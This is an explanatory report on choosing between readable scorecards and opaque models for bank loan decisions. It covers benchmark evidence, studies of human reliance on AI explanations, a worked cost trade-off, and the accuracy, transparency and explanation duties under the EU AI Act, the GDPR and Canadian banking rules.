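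Removing two of the original questions lowered every model's AUC by about 0.05, more than ten times the difference between the best and worst models. The questions were about an earlier heart-disease diagnosis and a chest scan, which may be consequences of the heart attack that the model is supposed to detect. A bank should therefore check both an opaque model and a scorecard for this kind of leakage before comparing them.

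Bin Tareaf and colleagues also used the EBM's readable structure to make it fairer. At one common cut-off, the model detected 89.0% of men's heart attacks but only 75.4% of women's. By editing the parts of the model that involved sex, and then adjusting the starting score for each group, they reduced the average gap from about 13 percentage points to 1. Separate cut-offs for men and women worked about as well, even on an opaque model, so the readable model's advantage was that people could see where the gap came from.

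The newest opaque models have a clear lead across many datasets. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) selected 51 datasets by hand from 1,053 for their public leaderboard, *TabArena*. It ranks methods by Elo, a rating system from chess. A method that leads by d points should beat its rival on a share 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of datasets, so a 400-point lead means winning on about 10 datasets out of 11.

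*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists the ratings of 99 methods. The last column of the table gives the formula's result for five of these methods. XGBoost is a popular opaque method that adds up many decision trees, and "tuned" means somebody adjusted the method's settings for each dataset.

| Method | Elo | Expected share of datasets on which it beats the tuned EBM |
|---|---|---|
| Best foundation model | 1,957 | 99% |
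| XGBoost, tuned | 1,336 | 66% |
| EBM, tuned | 1,220 | – |
| Random forest, default settings | 1,000 | 22% |
| Linear model, tuned | 949 | 17% |

Elo measures how often a method wins, but not by how much. Another column in the list gives the average reduction in error from switching to the best method for each dataset, which is 21% for the tuned EBM and 18% for tuned XGBoost. The EBM therefore shares most of its disadvantage with the opaque models of a few years ago, and the foundation models have overtaken both.

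*TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a developer's technical report, states that every method in TabArena's top ten is either a foundation model for tables or a highly optimised automatic system that selects and combines models. Kruschel and colleagues reached their conclusion before most of these models existed, so a bank can't use it to show that today's best opaque model has no advantage.

Researchers have checked this directly in lending, among other areas. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) tested 33 methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults. The foundation models TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2 had the best average results, even though the researchers did not tune them for the task. The gains were largest with few records or very few defaults, so a bank with a long history of ordinary personal loans may gain less than one that has just launched a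 new product.

These results don't show how much the bank would lose by using its own scorecard. An EBM may have a curve for each of 20 inputs and several tables for pairs of inputs. An analyst can study these, but an officer can't rework them in three minutes. The linear model, with a rating of 949, is closer in form to the scorecard. But logistic regression came within 0.004 of the best AUC in the heart-attack study, so a model with a low average rank may lose little on a particular dataset.

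TabArena also uses random splits, so the test cases resemble the training cases. Erickson and colleagues deliberately left out data that changes over time. The bank, however, trains on past customers and lends to future ones, so a model's lead on the leaderboard may shrink when the economy changes.

The bank can't choose the best readable model from a general ranking either. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* tested readable methods on 79 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes and found no stable ranking. Measurable features of the data, such as its size or the balance between the classes, didn't reliably predict which method would perform best. The study also found that methods designed to produce very small models took much longer to train. The bank should try several methods and allow for the computing time.

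### Images and language

Rudin's reply concerns data in which each input is meaningful on its own. The Skeptric blog post *Interpretable models with Cynthia Rudin* quotes the practical advice that follows from this position, which is to try several algorithms on such data and use the simplest if they perform similarly. With raw data, such as image pixels, a neural network may be the better choice.

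A single pixel has no such meaning. If a cat moves slightly to the left in a photograph, almost every pixel changes but the right answer stays the same. A GAM with one curve per pixel would be readable in form, but it could not recognise the cat in its new position. Similarly, in text, the effect of the word "not" depends on what follows it. *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), a survey of surveys, states more generally that complex models can be more accurate when the relationship itself is complex and there is enough varied data to learn it.

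If the bank required a readable model for its language-model assistant, it would have to reject every useful product. So it would have to rely on accuracy tests, checks of the assistant's explanations and disclosure by the supplier. It could still use the scorecard instead of the assistant to make the loan decision.

### Whether explanations make people more accurate

In the flat-price experiments, people who could read a model's weights were no better at noticing an absurd prediction than people who couldn't, and were sometimes worse. This gives little support for a bank accepting a less accurate model in the hope that officers who understand it will catch its mistakes.

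Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested post hoc explanations in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* In many earlier experiments, the AI was much more accurate than the people, so they could improve simply by following its advice. Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. About 1,600 online participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered questions from a law-school admission test.

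In some of the tasks, people who saw the AI's recommendation did better than either people or the AI alone. Adding explanations to the recommendation and its confidence level did not improve results further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, which helped when it was right but hurt when it was wrong.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. It measured effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual results. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, with a 95% interval from −0.39 to −0.07).

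The combination of people and AI outperformed either alone when people were better than the AI to begin with (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Whether the AI provided explanations made no significant difference. The experiments varied too much in task and design to rule out a benefit from explanations in some cases, but a supplier who claims that explanations help should have to show it for the task at hand.

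Language models seem to have the same problem. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer factual questions with a model's help. Explanations made them rely more on its answers, including the incorrect ones. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

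Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2024) offer a plausible reason. They argue that an explanation improves decisions only if it lets people verify the answer. A route drawn through a maze does this, since anyone can follow it to the exit. A list of the words that led a model to rate a review as positive doesn't, because the reader still has to judge the review. Loan decisions are even harder to verify, because no explanation can show whether an applicant will repay, though one can expose a wrong entry, such as an income with a missing digit.

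Even officers who are good at spotting wrong flags could cost the bank money. Suppose they overrule 100 flags and 80 of those applicants repay, compared with about 49 of every 100 flagged applicants overall. Accuracy rises from 92.2% to 92.8%, because the officers correct 80 errors and make 20 new ones. But the bank earns 80 × 1,000 = 80,000 and loses 20 × 10,000 = 200,000, a net loss of 120,000. By the bank's 1-in-11 rule, 10 of every 11 applicants the officers approve would have to repay for the bank to break even.

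The bank could still let officers overrule flags, since 80 people who could afford a loan would now get one. But explanations for officers need their own test, like the one suggested for the scorecard. Officers would decide old applications with and without the explanations, and the auditor would also compare their decisions with the flags. If the explanations don't improve decisions, the bank may still want them for handling complaints, but it shouldn't count on them to make up for an inaccurate model.

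### Ranking the requirements

De Martino and Palomba describe "contrasting trade-offs" between quality requirements as a pressing problem for people who build machine-learning systems. The bank can deal with its own trade-offs in five steps.

1. Before seeing any results, set a minimum for each requirement and decide how much a readable model is worth. Legal duties are minimums that the bank can't trade.
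2. Test the best readable and the best opaque models on the same cases. Discard any model that fails a minimum, and any that another model matches on every requirement and beats on at least one.
3. For each requirement that still conflicts with another, ask what it is for and whether something else would serve the purpose.
4. Try to improve the weaker model before giving up a requirement.
5. If a conflict remains, protect first the people who would suffer the harm and could not detect it themselves. Record who decided, why, and when the bank will look at the question again.

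The bank keeps its existing thresholds and decides that a scorecard its officers can rework is worth up to 300,000 for every 10,000 applicants. Setting this price in advance matters because a developer who already knows the results can always find one that favours the preferred model.

The second step eliminates the neural network with 20 inputs because it flags the same 940 people as the scorecard and is harder to understand. Software can help with this step when there are many candidates. *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2023) presents a method that optimizes performance and interpretability together and returns a set of models that balance the two differently, so that the customer rather than the developer chooses among them.

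Suppose the developer also offers a foundation model for tables, whose refusal letters pass all the tests. It identifies 80 defaulters whom the card misses, but misses 20 whom the card identifies.

| | Scorecard | Foundation model | Scorecard with a fourth row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defaulters caught | 480 | 540 | 520 |
| Good payers refused | 460 | 440 | 460 |
| Recall | 60% | 67.5% | 65% |
| Precision | 51.1% | 55.1% | 53.1% |
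| Cost to the bank | 3,660,000 | 3,040,000 | 3,260,000 |

The foundation model saves 620,000 compared with the original card. The 95% interval for the saving is roughly 400,000 to 800,000, so chance doesn't explain it, and even the lower end exceeds the price the bank has set.

The bank wanted a readable model for two reasons. The first was to let officers check a disputed flag without the developer. The auditor could do that by rerunning the foundation model, if the bank paid for the time. The second was that someone reading the card might discover a fault nobody had thought to test for, like the 3 points for a surgeon who has just changed jobs. The bank finds no good substitute for that, so it keeps the card for now.

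Instead, it has the developer study the defaulters whom only the foundation model caught. Many had used nearly all the credit on their cards, which the scorecard does not include. Adding a fourth row for this input lets the scorecard catch 520 defaulters. The foundation model is now only 220,000 cheaper, less than the 300,000 the bank was willing to pay, so the bank keeps the scorecard. If the fourth row had not helped, the developer could have tried other readable methods before the bank gave up the requirement. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) recommends looking at EBMs and at penalised logistic tree regression, which feeds simple rules from small decision trees into a logistic regression. An analyst could still read either model, though an officer might not be able to rework it by hand.

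The fifth step concerns people outside the bank. The scorecard refuses 20 more good payers than the foundation model does, and these people don't know that they were refused because of the bank's preference. The bank could reduce this number by raising the pass mark for a flag, which would lead to more defaults, or by sending flags close to the pass mark to a second officer. It records the 20 refusals next to the 220,000 and names the director who accepted both.

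If the other requirements conflict, the bank puts the auditor's access to the files first, because without it nobody can establish whether the system meets the rest. Truthful refusal letters come second, since applicants can't detect a false reason. The readable card and accuracy above the agreed minimum come next, and the bank trades one against the other at the rate it has set. Publishing the full scorecard comes last. The bank will publish what the card measures and how often it is wrong, but will withhold the exact points from the public while it has evidence that brokers would exploit them.

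The developer must repeat the comparison at each yearly accuracy test, using the best models then available. The fourth row may stop helping once customers' habits change, and a newer foundation model may push the gap above 300,000 again.

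## Reading the four words in law

The bank can trade its own requirements against each other, but not its legal duties. If it lends in the European Union, the main duties for its loan model come from the AI Act of 2024, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which regulates the use of personal data. Both laws contain some of the bank's four words, but not always with the same meanings as in the contract.

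The four questions for reading a definition also work for a legal text, but the bank must also ask who owes the duty and from what date it applies. It should read the articles before the headings, because a heading may use one word for several duties. It should also read them before the recitals, the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law that give the reasons for it. Recitals can help a court interpret an article, but they create no duties of their own.

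### The AI Act, provision by provision

The Act divides duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. The developer of the loan network is normally the provider and the bank is the deployer, but if the bank puts the network into service under its own name, it also takes on the provider's duties. The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring that can deny people a loan as a high-risk use.

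| Provision | Key words | Who owes what to whom | Property it demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | "Transparent", "interpret" | The provider gives deployers a system whose output they can interpret, with instructions | Mostly transparency, with a little explainability |
| Article 15 | "Accuracy" | The provider reaches an appropriate level and declares it to deployers | Accuracy, and transparency about it |
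| Article 50 | "Transparency" (in the heading) | Providers and deployers tell people about AI interaction and AI-made content | Transparency |
| Article 86 | "Explanations" | The deployer explains a decision to the person it affects | Explainability |
| Recital 27 | "Transparency", "explainability" | Nobody owes anything under a recital | Transparency, with explainability as a part of it |

*Article 13*, as given on the European Commission's page, requires a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. Deployers have to be able to interpret the output, not the model, so a network whose inner workings nobody can interpret may comply. A loan officer, for example, needs to know what a flag on an application means, how often flags are wrong and when not to rely on one. The Commission's summary above the article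 uses "understand" instead of "interpret", which supports this reading, although the summary isn't legally binding.

Most of Article 13 concerns disclosure. The provider must supply instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear" and that deployers can understand. The auditor's three tests of the transparency requirement (delivery, truth and completeness, and understanding) therefore suit this duty well. The instructions must include the system's purpose, its accuracy, any foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy and, when appropriate, its performance for specific groups. For example, the loan network's developer would have to disclose that precision drops when fewer applicants default.

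Explainability has a smaller role in the article. The instructions must describe, "where applicable", the system's technical capabilities to provide information relevant to explaining its output. A developer whose network has no such capabilities could argue that this requirement doesn't apply. Article 13 gives refused applicants no information, because the instructions are for deployers.

Article 15, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. It sets no threshold and names no measure, but the provider must declare the accuracy levels and "the relevant accuracy metrics" in the instructions. A developer might declare only that the network is 92.2% accurate, but an authority could object that this figure isn't relevant when approving everyone scores 92.0%. The bank's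 own thresholds for recall and precision therefore remain useful, since they specify what "appropriate" means for its loans.

Article 50 is about disclosure in a narrow sense. According to the European Commission, providers must make sure people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system, and must add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content. Deployers must tell people about emotion recognition, biometric categorisation and deepfakes, and about AI-written texts on matters of public interest if no human has reviewed them. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that people must receive this information clearly and no later than their first interaction or exposure.

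This covers the bank's language-model assistant, but probably not its loan network, because applicants fill in a form and never deal with the network directly. A sentence at the start of the chat could be enough to tell customers they are talking to a machine, even if it doesn't explain how the machine works. The notice on the bank's loan application form is instead based on Article 26(11), which requires deployers of high-risk systems that make or assist decisions about people to inform those people.

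*Article 86*, as given on the European Commission's page, gives affected people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part the system played in reaching a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

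This explanation concerns the whole decision, including what the officer did, which the bank's tested letters don't cover. Article 86 doesn't mention challenging the decision, but the European consumer organisation BEUC (2026) argues that the information must enable consumers to challenge it effectively, which is a stricter standard than understanding alone.

Recital 27 draws on ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote for the Commission in 2019. It describes transparency as including traceability and explainability. Transparency also includes telling people that they are dealing with AI, informing deployers of a system's capabilities and limits, and informing affected people of their rights. A lawyer could cite the recital to argue that "transparent" in Article 13 includes some explainability. But the recital can't give applicants a right under Article 13, because the article names only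 deployers.

### What applies in December 2026

Duties for high-risk systems in areas such as lending were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because of delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Articles 13, 15 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they belong to regulated products, such as medical devices.

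If a high-risk system is in service before the relevant date, the Act applies to its operators only if its design changes significantly after that date. Public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030. A private bank that starts using its network in November 2027 could therefore avoid these duties for years. Retraining the same network on new records may not count as a significant change in design, but replacing it with a foundation model surely would.

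Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. The Omnibus gave providers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks, and that grace period has ended. The European Commission published its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) on 20 July to help authorities and companies apply the article consistently. Despite their general title, the guidelines concern Article 50, so the bank needs other guidance on what "sufficiently transparent" means in Article 13.

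It is less clear when Article 86 applies. The Omnibus postponed only parts of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. Article 86 therefore appears to follow the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* page also gives. But the right depends on the system being high-risk, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply to lending until 2 December 2027. The exemption for older systems also covers the whole Act except its prohibitions, not just Chapter III.

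The second reading seems stronger, so a refused applicant probably can't enforce Article 86 against the bank yet. A cautious bank would still provide the explanation, because the GDPR may already require much of it. Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law doesn't provide the same right.

The bank also can't rely on a harmonised standard for accuracy or transparency. Once the Commission has cited such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it complies with the corresponding parts of the Act. *AI Act and Standardization* (Portail Qualité, 2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, listed the transparency standard, prEN 18229-2, as still in development in July. The accuracy standard is at an earlier stage, since DIN, the German standards body, opened its project for it only on 4 August 2026, according to its *AI trustworthiness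 framework* page.

A completed standard isn't automatically harmonised. EN 18286, on quality management for the AI Act, passed its final vote in June, but CEN's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), still marked it "Not Harmonized" at that stage. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission reviews standards after publication to decide whether it can cite them. A supplier that advertises compliance with an ISO standard may have done useful work, but compliance alone doesn't create the legal presumption.

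### The ten-euro phone contract

The GDPR already gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union established this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) rated CK as not creditworthy.

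CK complained to the Austrian data-protection authority, which ordered D&B to disclose meaningful information about the logic involved. D&B went to court, claiming a trade secret. It had told CK little except that certain socio-demographic data had "equal weighting" in the score. An Austrian federal court found in 2019 that this was not enough, but D&B provided nothing further, and the City of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling. CK then sued the city.

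The Vienna court hearing that case appointed an expert to work out what D&B had to disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value D&B had assigned to CK for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. D&B was also to provide a list of other scores from the same calculation so that CK could check the information. The information D&B had already given CK was suspect because it indicated very good credit standing, whereas the real assessment had led to the refusal. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required.

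The answer depended on the phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved" in Article 15 of the GDPR. The Court compared the translations, which all have equal legal force. The Dutch word for "meaningful" suggests usefulness, the Romanian word relevance and the Spanish word importance, while the German and English words can also suggest that the information is easy to understand. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so the information must satisfy all of them. For "logic", the Czech and Polish versions use words meaning "procedure" and "principles", and the Court adopted both.

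People have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. It is meant to let them express their view and contest the decision, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it.

As the bank's contract defines the terms, this is explainability for the applicant, and the words "actually applied" point to the rationale rather than a justification. The letter that gave low income as the reason for a flag caused by the postcode would therefore fail. "Transparent" here describes the explanation, whereas in Article 13 of the AI Act it describes the system's operation.

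A complex formula does not meet this standard, nor does a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The network's 12,100 weights would therefore not count as an explanation. But a system's complexity doesn't excuse a company from explaining it. The bank may use a network that nobody can read, provided the bank can explain the results. A nine-entry scorecard with the applicant's points marked on it might well be simple enough to count as an explanation.

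The Court also suggested that the Vienna court could accept an explanation that tells the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual, like the sentence in the bank's letter about an income of 31,000. It may not be enough by itself, since the Court also requires that people can understand which of their personal data the company used.

D&B also could not withhold the information just by claiming that it was a trade secret. EU law defines a trade secret as information that is not generally known or readily accessible in its field, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. A company that claims this protection must give the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. The same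 applies to other people's personal data, such as the list of scores that the expert wanted CK to have.

Austria had a rule that generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR rules this out, because a member state can't decide the outcome of a case-by-case assessment in advance. The bank's contract already bars the developer from citing confidentiality to withhold anything from the auditor. That ban should also cover requests from the authority and the courts, or the bank could be ordered to submit files that the developer refuses to release.

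The right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, but it may still apply to the bank even though its officers formally make the final decision. According to a summary on Mondaq, the Court held in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it. That case involved two companies, but an applicant could make the same argument against a bank whose officers approve nearly every flag. If the officers exercise real judgement, the GDPR right may not apply, and Article 86 of the AI Act becomes more important because it also covers decisions in which people take part.

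### Accurate data and accurate predictions

In the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, "accuracy" refers to whether personal data are correct and whether D&B's explanation is true, never to the share of correct predictions. The UK data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, distinguishes the data-protection sense from the statistical one in its guidance. That guidance also helps with EU law because the UK's rules derive from the GDPR. It has been under review since a new data act became law in June 2025.

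The ICO's *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023) uses "accuracy" for the legal principle that personal data must not be incorrect or misleading as to any matter of fact, and "statistical accuracy" for how often an AI system gives the right answer. A system doesn't have to be 100% statistically accurate to comply with the accuracy principle.

Suppose the network flags an applicant who entered every detail correctly and would have repaid. The prediction is wrong even though the data are accurate. Now suppose the bank's records are missing a digit from another applicant's income, and the network correctly predicts that this person will default. The bank still has to correct the inaccurate data.

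The network's 460 wrong flags therefore do not breach the accuracy principle, as long as the bank records them as predictions. The ICO advises organisations to mark such outputs as statistically informed guesses and to record where they came from. An entry such as "flagged as likely to default by network version 3" would be acceptable, but "defaulter" would be false of someone who has never missed a payment. If the bank later discovers that a flag relied on wrong data or a faulty model, it should record that too. Anyone who could be affected by a wrong inference may ask the bank to add information countering it.

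Poor predictions can still break the law, because the ICO treats statistical accuracy as part of the separate principle that organisations must use personal data fairly. It expects a system to be accurate enough for its purpose and recommends choosing measures, such as precision and recall, that reflect how each kind of error affects people. It also tells organisations to set and document thresholds for retraining a model. The bank's accuracy test would be good evidence of statistical accuracy, but it wouldn't show whether the bank corrects a wrong income figure when a customer complains.

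### Canada's rule for banks

Canada's banking supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), treats the subject as a question of risk to banks. OSFI published *Guideline E-23* on model risk management in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. The guideline covers banks, insurers and trust companies. According to the law firm Blakes, it imposes requirements on federally regulated institutions' use of AI models, unlike NIST's voluntary framework.

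OSFI's *Guideline E-23* applies to every kind of model, and OSFI's *Backgrounder* states that it does not prohibit any particular modelling approach. The letter accompanying the guideline reports that institutions asked for more guidance on explainability and that OSFI added some for each part of a model's lifecycle. OSFI's expectations depend on an institution's size, complexity and risk profile, among other things.

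OSFI is mainly concerned that a bank might rely on a model that fails. An explanation that only the bank's own model reviewers can follow might address that concern well, but it would not satisfy the EU Court, which requires one that the affected person can understand. A bank that operates in both places should therefore prepare two explanations and not assume that approval of one covers the other.

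### The bank's duties in the EU and the evidence for each

We assume in the table that the bank's flags count as automated decisions under the GDPR, that the developer is the provider of the loan network, and that the network is not exempt as an older system.

| Duty | Who owes it, and from when | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tell applicants about automated decisions, their logic and their consequences (GDPR, Articles 13 and 14) | The bank, now | The notice on the application form, with the logic and consequences added, and records that it appeared |
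| Explain an automated decision on request (GDPR, Article 15) | The bank, now | Letters that passed the reruns and the applicants' questions, with a list of all the data used |
| Keep personal data accurate (GDPR) | The bank, now | Checks of the entries, a log of corrections, and records that mark flags as predictions |
| Tell customers that the assistant is an AI system (AI Act, Article 50) | The assistant's provider, since 2 August 2026 | The opening message, and a test that it appears in every chat |
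| Explain the system's role and the main elements of a decision (AI Act, Article 86) | The bank, probably from 2 December 2027, arguably already | The refusal letter, with the officer's recorded reasons |
| Tell applicants that a high-risk system helps decide (AI Act, Article 26) | The bank, from 2 December 2027 | The notice on the application form, and records that it appeared |
| Supply usable instructions (AI Act, Article 13) | The developer, from 2 December 2027 | The full instructions, the two-page guide based on them, and the officers' test results |
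| Reach and declare appropriate accuracy (AI Act, Article 15) | The developer, from 2 December 2027 | The auditor's report with all four counts, the yearly re-tests, and the declared recall and precision |

The bank's existing tests produce much of this evidence, but its refusal letters need two additions. The letters name at most three of the network's 20 inputs, so the bank should attach the full list, with the values it held for the applicant. They also explain only the flag, so officers will have to record their own reasons when they refuse a loan.

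None of these duties requires a model that people can read. The bank could replace its scorecard with an opaque network and still comply, provided it could explain each refusal truthfully. The bank therefore chose for itself the 300,000 it is willing to pay for a readable card, and it may change that amount without breaking any rule in the table.
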